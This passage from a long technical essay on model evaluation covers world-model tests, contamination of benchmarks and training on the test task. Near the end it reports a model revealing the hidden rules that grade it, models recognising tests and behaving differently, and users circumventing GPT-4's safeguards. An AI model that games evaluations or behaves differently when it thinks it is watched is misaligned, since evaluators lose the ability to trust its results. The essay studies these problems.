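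The model loses track of its location because the patterns for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the network's internal space. When the signal for the current location is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly in situations that were rare in training. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while Vafa and colleagues' map-drawing test used places typically 32 moves apart. Situations at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of that test.

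The low compression scores have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, they could identify the correct shared intersection from the internal activity after both routes. When they moved the destination farther away and left the routes unchanged, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although they could still identify the location 99.8% of the time. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test pairs so that trouble planning unusually long routes would not be counted as errors in the map.

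For the random-walk model, this is strong evidence against the original verdict. It may also explain why the check with random mistakes was misleading, since the model's mistakes occur mostly in particular situations. But losing track of the location doesn't explain every failure. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location throughout the ride, success on their hardest detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

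The models trained on shortest routes did badly on the internal tests too. The smaller one found the shortest route 97% of the time, but only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard, and the readout identified the correct next intersection only 23.5% of the time. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore still looks right for that model. Whether a model has a wrong map or loses track of its position on a correct one may not matter to a taxi passenger, since both cause wrong turns, but it would matter to an engineer, because the two faults need different repairs.

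### Planets with a different law in every galaxy

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict them. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to test whether it would learn more than how to predict orbits. Its predicted positions for new systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation.

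For the second test, they fine-tuned the network on a small amount of data for a new task that depends on the same physics. They reasoned from Wolpert's theorem that limited data always allow many ways to extrapolate, so the way a network does it reveals which functions it favours. The new task was to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues then had a program search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. In five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had a collection of heuristics instead of a single law.

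The test itself may explain part of the result. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the positions alone give little information about the size of the force. This can't explain all of it, because three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, even though the distance can be calculated from the positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another obstacle in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the token representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear readout of the coordinates from these representations had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, so a circular orbit came out as a few fuzzy clusters. A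 network without accurate distances can hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on exact coordinates in a simpler setting, with one planet and a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They measured how accurately a linear readout could recover two kinds of quantity from the network's activity:

| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Size and shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
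|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given two positions of a planet, the network seems to calculate forces, as Newton did. With 100 positions, it seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and it predicts the orbit more accurately over long stretches. Someone who tested the 100-position network only for forces would report that it had missed the physics, but if they tested it for ellipses, they would report that it had found Kepler's first law.

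Liu and colleagues regard the Newtonian network as having real understanding and the other as a curve-fitter, though the ellipse is exactly right for a single undisturbed planet. The two rules would give different predictions if, say, a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in unfamiliar situations. They relied on readouts, so their results don't show whether that network would pass the fine-tuning test.

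### The same model in a different setup

A verdict can also change when the questions and the model stay the same but the setup differs, such as the instructions and tools the model gets. For example, a model might score 100% on a reasoning test with a setup adapted to it and 70% with the standard setup.

The perfect score would show that the model can answer every question when it has a suitable setup. The 30 points it lost in the standard setup would therefore be poor evidence that it lacks the necessary reasoning ability. But the 100% would depend on both the model and the setup, so a user with a different setup couldn't use it to predict their own results. The standard setup has the advantage of comparing models under the same conditions, although those conditions may suit some models better than others.

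In *SILICA*, Xu and Guan (2026) ran a single model in different ways to test whether it can recognise when the evidence is insufficient. Each problem describes an invented language with eight yes-or-no features, which allows 256 versions. The rules and dictionary entries in the problem narrow these to 16. In one problem, all 16 versions translate "helu" as "fox", so the model should answer a question about that word. But eight of them put the subject first and eight put the verb first, so it should decline to answer a question about word order.

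When it had to respond without visible reasoning, a model with 235 billion parameters answered about as often when the evidence was insufficient as when it was sufficient, and it got none of the 192 sets of eight linked questions completely right. When Xu and Guan let the same model write out its reasoning, its balanced score rose to 67.1%, compared with 50% for a program that always declines, and it got 11 of the 192 sets completely right. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, didn't benefit. The first result alone would suggest that the large model can't tell whether the evidence is sufficient. With both results, we can say that it has some of this ability but needs written steps to use it, and that even then it fails on 94% of the sets.

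### Shortcuts and obstacles

In these disputes, we may wrongly conclude that a model learned a rule when a shortcut was enough to pass the test, or that it lacks an ability when it failed because the test also required something else, such as planning a very long route or working without notes.

How much a result should change our minds depends on how likely it was under each explanation. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to follow the rule or use a shortcut. If a rule-follower would pass the test 99% of the time and a shortcut user 93%, a pass raises the probability of the rule only from 50% to

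$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.93}\approx 52\%.$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to have learned the rule or a shortcut. If rule-followers always pass a test and shortcut users pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model learned the rule from 50% to 91%. The effect of a failure also depends on how likely each kind of model is to fail. If an obstacle in the test would make 40% of rule-followers fail, and 60% of shortcut users would fail, a failure lowers the probability of the rule only from 50% to 40%.

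Researchers can detect a shortcut by building cases in which it gives a different answer from the rule, as Zhang and colleagues did when they balanced the number of rules. Xu and Guan did this before they tested any language model. In their first design, a simple program that ignored the evidence correctly chose whether to answer or decline 93% of the time, so they discarded it. A second design leaked the answers through the number of remaining languages. In the final version, all the shortcut programs they tried scored exactly 50%. This rules out those shortcuts, but not every possible one.

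Testing for an obstacle requires the opposite experiment, which keeps the ability the same and changes only the suspected obstacle. Beckmann and colleagues did this by moving the taxi's destination and leaving the route alone. If the score falls sharply while the model demonstrably still has the knowledge, the test was also measuring something else.

An apparent shortcut is sometimes compatible with the rule. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on the board game Othello to predict where the pieces were. The network often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, which suggests it groups boards by their legal moves and ignores finer differences. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where 91% of intersections had patterns closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, though the researchers could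 still tell individual intersections apart. They argue that the grouping helps, because a model that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits still makes a legal turn.

Whether a difficulty in a test is a side issue depends on the claim being tested. Keeping track of a taxi's location is a side issue if the claim is that the network contains a street map, but not if the claim is that it can navigate. It also matters which error would do more harm. A taxi company should worry most about crediting a model with a rule it doesn't have. For someone checking whether a model could help build a weapon, the main worry should be missing an ability that a better setup would bring out.

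### Can enough varied tests settle the matter?

Every time Zhang and colleagues enlarged the training data, another change to the problems exposed new errors. Two theorems support a version of the idea that a model which passes a wide enough range of tests must have learned the rule.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents, which are systems that make decisions to achieve a goal. An agent's regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy. A causal model of its environment describes which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it also predicts what happens when someone intervenes. In outline, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, whose error shrinks to zero as the regret does.

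The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a program can flag a patient as ill. It gains a point if the patient is ill, loses a point if not, and gets nothing for not flagging. With no other information, the best policy is to flag whenever the probability of illness is above 50%. Let $p$ be the share of patients who are ill, and suppose an intervention makes a randomly chosen share $q$ of all patients ill. The program should start flagging when

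$$q+(1-q)p=\tfrac12.$$

If we see it switch at $q=0.375$, we can work out that $p=0.2$ without being told how common the illness is. Now suppose everyone has to smoke and the switch moves to $q=0.167$. Then $p$ must have risen to 0.4, so smoking influences the illness. If smoking and illness occurred together only because of a third factor, forcing people to smoke would not have moved the switch.

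The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe, and under all random mixtures of these interventions. It is told which change has occurred, which makes its task easier and the theorem stronger. Its decisions must not affect the variables that determine its score, although Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without this condition. The proof also fails in some exceptional environments, but these have measure zero among all possible environments. Agents that handle only some of the interventions may need only part of the causal model.

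Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, and each action leads to a given next state with a fixed probability $P$. A goal can combine up to $n$ steps, and on every goal the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each $P$ with an error of at most

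$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and goals of up to 51 steps, the limit is about 0.11. Lowering it to 0.011 requires goals of about 5,000 steps.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, describe a version of the method that is easy to follow. Suppose a door opens with unknown probability $p$ each time a robot pushes it. We let the robot choose between two goals, having the door open exactly $r$ times in $n$ pushes or exactly $r+1$ times. The second is more likely when

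$$\frac{\Pr(r+1)}{\Pr(r)}=\frac{n-r}{r+1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}>1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

If a perfect robot prefers 30 openings to 29 in 99 pushes, but does not prefer 31 to 30, we can infer that $p$ is between 0.30 and 0.31.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. They also prove that, as an exception, an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that the policy of an agent that is optimal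 for only a single reward doesn't contain full information about the environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything, and weakens the requirement of generality. Lu and colleagues criticise the requirement that one failure rate hold for all goals. They prove that any imperfect agent that decides only from its current state and its goal will miss any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum goal length and whose proof uses only $n$ goals for each probability, but it supports their proposal to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time.

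Even a certified agent may not have learned about rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, then with 51 steps and $\delta=0.1$ the limit on the error is about 0.007. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the accident as impossible.

It is also hard to show that a real agent meets the conditions. In the 2024 theorem, the share $q$ can be any number from 0 to 1, so a finite test can only sample the uncountably many mixtures. In the 2025 theorem, the evaluator has to compare the agent with the best possible policy, which normally requires already knowing the environment's probabilities. Lu and colleagues' certification method takes the true probability as an input. The theorems are most useful as statements about what a capable agent needs.

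They also don't identify the agent's method. A lookup table with the best decision for every intervention would meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem, and we could extract a causal model from it, although it does no causal reasoning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Showing that a network uses what it encodes requires intervening on its internal activity, as Beckmann and colleagues did.

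### Which test supports which conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend starting from the conclusion somebody wants to draw, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each one, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit. The table applies this to the main kinds of test:

| Evaluation regime | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The predictor fits those examples | Its output on all other inputs |
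| New examples from the same distribution | Its average accuracy on that population, within a margin of error | Whether it relies on shortcuts that work only there |
| The same problems in different proportions | Its accuracy doesn't depend on the original mix | Other mixes, including deliberately chosen ones |
| Cases balanced against a known shortcut | That shortcut alone doesn't explain the score | Shortcuts nobody has thought of |
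| Longer problems or forced detours | It still works under those conditions | After a failure, whether the rule is missing or something else went wrong |
| Fine-tuning on a related task | Earlier training makes the new task easier to learn | Whether it uses the same knowledge in its original task |
| Readouts of internal activity | The information is present in the network | Whether the network uses it |
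| Edits to internal activity | The network uses the information in the cases tested | Whether it does so reliably elsewhere |
| A setup adapted to the model | What the model and that setup can do together | How it performs in other setups |
| Low regret under every intervention in the 2024 theorem | The policy encodes an approximate causal model | How the agent makes its decisions |

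## Which population does a language model's score describe?

A language model's inputs are texts. Its training data may include much of the public internet, its test questions may be on the internet too, and its users can type whatever they like. A good score might therefore describe how well the model predicts web pages, answers one published set of questions, or serves its users, and a model can do well at one of these and badly at another.

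### Can we list every text?

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only finitely many texts of any given length. We can list all the one-token texts, then all the two-token texts, and so on. Every finite text appears somewhere on this list, so finite texts are countable. Infinite sequences of tokens are uncountable, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out, for much the same reason that the numbers between 0 and 1 are.

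Infinite sequences may seem irrelevant, but a model that writes one token at a time has only some probability of stopping after each. If that probability is always one half, the text is certain to end sooner or later. If it shrinks quickly, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the probability of never stopping is

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac89\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}\cdots=\tfrac12.$$

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) calls a model tight if its probability of never stopping is zero. In practice, a length limit prevents endless texts, so the set of possible texts is finite, though enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ texts of exactly 1,000 tokens.

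The uncountable test set is therefore only an idealisation for language models. Every text with nonzero probability is an atom, so a model with zero risk can't be wrong on any of them, unlike the pass-fail predictor, which was wrong at every fraction. But most of these atoms have such low probability that a sample will practically never include the same long text twice by chance, so memorising them is about as useless as memorising exact grades.

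Some texts do recur. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times in the training set of C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. The passage also occurred 61 times in the validation set, the held-out text that developers use to monitor a model. Near-copies are more common. In C4, 4.6% of validation documents have a near-copy in the training set, and the figure for RealNews, a collection of news articles, is 14.35%.

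Memorising such passages improves a model's score. The score is accurate if the target population is the web as a crawler finds it, copies included. But it overstates how well the model handles new text, and Lee and colleagues warn that this can lead researchers to prefer models that overfit.

What counts as a copy also depends on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the changes that different documents would make to a model's weights during training. In weak models, a document and its translation were often no more alike in this respect than two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, they pushed the weights in increasingly similar directions. Suppose $n$ documents express $K$ equally common meanings, and $\rho$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the changes made by two versions of the same meaning. Under simplified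 assumptions, the documents are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent ones. Ten million documents with one million meanings are worth about five million to a model with $\rho=0.1$, but only one million to a model with $\rho=0.9$.

### Learning from each example once

Training error is usually a poor guide to error on new examples because training has already fitted the predictor to the old ones. This problem disappears if training uses each example only once. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that most pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumes a single pass over the data.

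Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, explains the argument. At step $t$, the model has weights $w_t$, which depend only on earlier examples. The training program draws a new batch $z_t$ and computes the loss before it updates the weights. If the batch is a random draw from the population, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(w_t;z_t)\mid w_t\big]=R(w_t).$$

Each batch is in effect a small, fresh test set, so its average loss is an unbiased estimate of the current population risk. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) had already noted that, on average, the updates follow the gradient of the population risk.

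Suppose the memoriser receives students' grades one at a time, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and predicts each result before storing it. It will be right about half the time throughout the first pass, which is also its accuracy on the population. In a second pass over the same students it will always be right, but it will be no better at predicting results for new students.

The estimate applies only to the weights at that moment, so an average over the whole run mixes the final model's losses with those of much worse earlier versions. It also applies only to the mixture of text that the batches come from. If the last part of training is computer code, the last losses measure the model's performance on code.

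Repeated documents don't necessarily bias the estimate. If a passage makes up 0.02% of the population, independent draws will include it repeatedly, and the loss will correctly reflect the benefit of memorising it. But if the copies are an accident of data collection, the loss will be too low for a population without them. Suppose 10% of the tokens in a batch are copies with an average loss of 1 nat, and the rest have an average loss of 3 nats. The batch loss is 2.8 nats, while the loss on new text is 3 nats.

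Copies can also make the model itself worse. In the experiments of *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, and only the number of repeats varied. An intermediate number did the most harm. At the largest scale tested, a run without repetition could have matched the worst setting's loss with about two-thirds of the computing power.

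When a model makes several passes over its training data, its weights already depend on the examples it sees again, and training loss can fall while population risk rises. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling.

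A model's loss on held-out text can still understate its loss on the whole population if the held-out text resembles the training data. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared the loss on clean held-out text with the loss on text that overlapped heavily with the training pool. A 50-million-parameter model that had never trained on the pool had a loss 0.074 nats lower on the overlapping text, so that text was slightly easier. The difference was 0.129 nats after one pass over the pool and 0.579 after 48.

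Developers usually fine-tune the model after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that many recent training pipelines make several passes over the fine-tuning data. In those pipelines, the one-pass argument doesn't apply to the fine-tuning loss. The pretraining loss isn't a substitute, because it measured how well a model with different weights predicted web text rather than answered users.

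### Leaked and imitated test questions

People mostly judge language models by benchmarks, and published questions can end up in the training data. One way to check for this is to write new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, which they called GSM1k and kept private.

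*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested models on new problems designed to be as difficult as those in GSM8K, an existing benchmark. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Some models still did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to lose more accuracy. The leading models of the time lost very little. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half the new problems, so it had not merely memorised answers.

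Another check is to alter the old questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of the set with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest this could be because the original questions leaked into the training data.

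They also took the large variation between versions as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile, but the general drop is better evidence, because chance alone can cause this much variation. One model's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

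Results for newer models are mixed. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, examined benchmarks in which models repair real software bugs and removed the tasks whose solutions were probably in the training data. The ten best submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. But the effect of removing such tasks shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models, which suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the solution.

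*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found severe leakage in some models released since then. The researchers tested four base models, which have had no fine-tuning for chat. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and reproduced a typing error. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four, at 85.2. When the researchers gave it no credit for any question it had reproduced, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. The scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base fell by only 1.5 and 1.3 points.

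The adjusted score is a deliberately harsh measure, because a model might have solved a leaked question anyway. We can use the published figures to work out how often ERNIE was right on the questions it did not reproduce:

| Benchmark | Questions reproduced | Original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
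| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

The model did almost as well on these questions as on the whole test. It may be good at the tasks, or it may have memorised the other questions too without writing them out. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but we can't tell from either score how the model would do on new questions. We could find out only by testing it on some.

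The same researchers tested fine-tuned models that work as agents. One task asked for a four-part harmony but didn't mention vocal ranges. When they prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. On 89 programming tasks, its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed. The drop could be due to the model's familiarity with the original tasks, but the changed tasks could also be harder. Ruling that out would require a difficulty check like the one Zhang and colleagues did.

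Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because reworded versions can remain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these items.

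They then fine-tuned the model on imitations of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half. It hardly changed on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, although the model was close to guessing on those, so the comparison is weak. The gain on the unseen half is real generalisation, and a held-out test of MuSR questions would confirm it. But the gain may extend to a population little wider than MuSR, while people quote the score as a measure of reasoning.

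### Better models or better preparation?

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of question without using any test questions. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark examples. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practices training on the test task. They consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

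Researchers tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, both differences shrank to half a point.

In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two benchmarks on which newer models had no clear advantage. Both tested which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the same questions were presented in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. This is good evidence that familiarity with the format had caused much of the difference on MMLU. The maths result is harder to interpret, because the practice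 material included about 600,000 worked problems and could have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, familiarise models with a task using much less material. They start with a single question and its answer, then have the model practise on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. Before this treatment, versions of one model fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original, but afterwards the gap nearly vanished. A version trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so not every gain came from familiarity.

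In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt asks whether we would prefer a worse student who prepared well for the exam or a better student who prepared less. For language models, the answer depends on the intended use. Someone who will fine-tune a model for a new task should compare models after equal preparation. Someone who will use a model as it is, on questions like those in the test, should compare unadjusted scores, because the better-prepared model will give more right answers.

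### From benchmarks to users

A benchmark's overall score also depends on how it weights its tasks, and users' requests rarely come in the same proportions. Hardt reports that in popular benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the best ones, even though the best models themselves haven't changed.

After release, people also use a model in ways its testers didn't foresee, and a test before release can't sample those uses. Chan mentions in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that users found ways around GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release. People discovered only after GPT-3's release that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance on many tasks.

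Agents add a difficulty of their own, because their actions affect which situations they face next. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps when the previous step went well, but on 90% of steps that follow an error, because it is then in a situation that its training hardly covered. A test based on records of faultless work would measure an error rate of 1%. In long runs of its own, the share $u$ of steps that go wrong satisfies

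$$u=0.01(1-u)+0.9u,$$

so $u$ is about 9%. The taxi model trained on shortest routes had this weakness, since it failed most rides when random detours were frequent. Two agents with the same job can therefore face different populations, and a fair test has to let each of them complete whole tasks.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, distinguishes two causes. The task itself may seem suspicious, for example because it is a high-stakes job that nobody would yet give to an AI system, or details of the simulated environment may reveal the test. A test with suspicious tasks can still represent deployment if those tasks are equally common in real use, because they will arouse the same suspicion there. Clues in the environment are a greater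 problem because they occur only in tests. To separate the two causes, the researchers compared the tests with records they had collected of models in real deployments.

Suppose that, in a test, a new model submits malicious code less often than its predecessor did but more often writes that it is being tested. We couldn't tell from these results alone how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

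Since no test can cover everything users will do, Chan proposes scoring how well evaluators predict a model's behaviour. A developer would receive the results of some tests and descriptions of others, then predict the results of the others without running them. If the predictions were hardly better than guesses, a regulator could demand more testing or block the release. Jones and colleagues similarly checked their forecasts of rare harmful responses against larger sets of prompts.

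Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be just as useful, and that people may be so bad at these predictions that scoring them individually has little value. If a model recognises tests, evaluators could predict its behaviour in the second group of tests perfectly and still be wrong about how it behaves with users. Scoring the predictions against records of real use would avoid this problem, but those records exist only once people are using the model.
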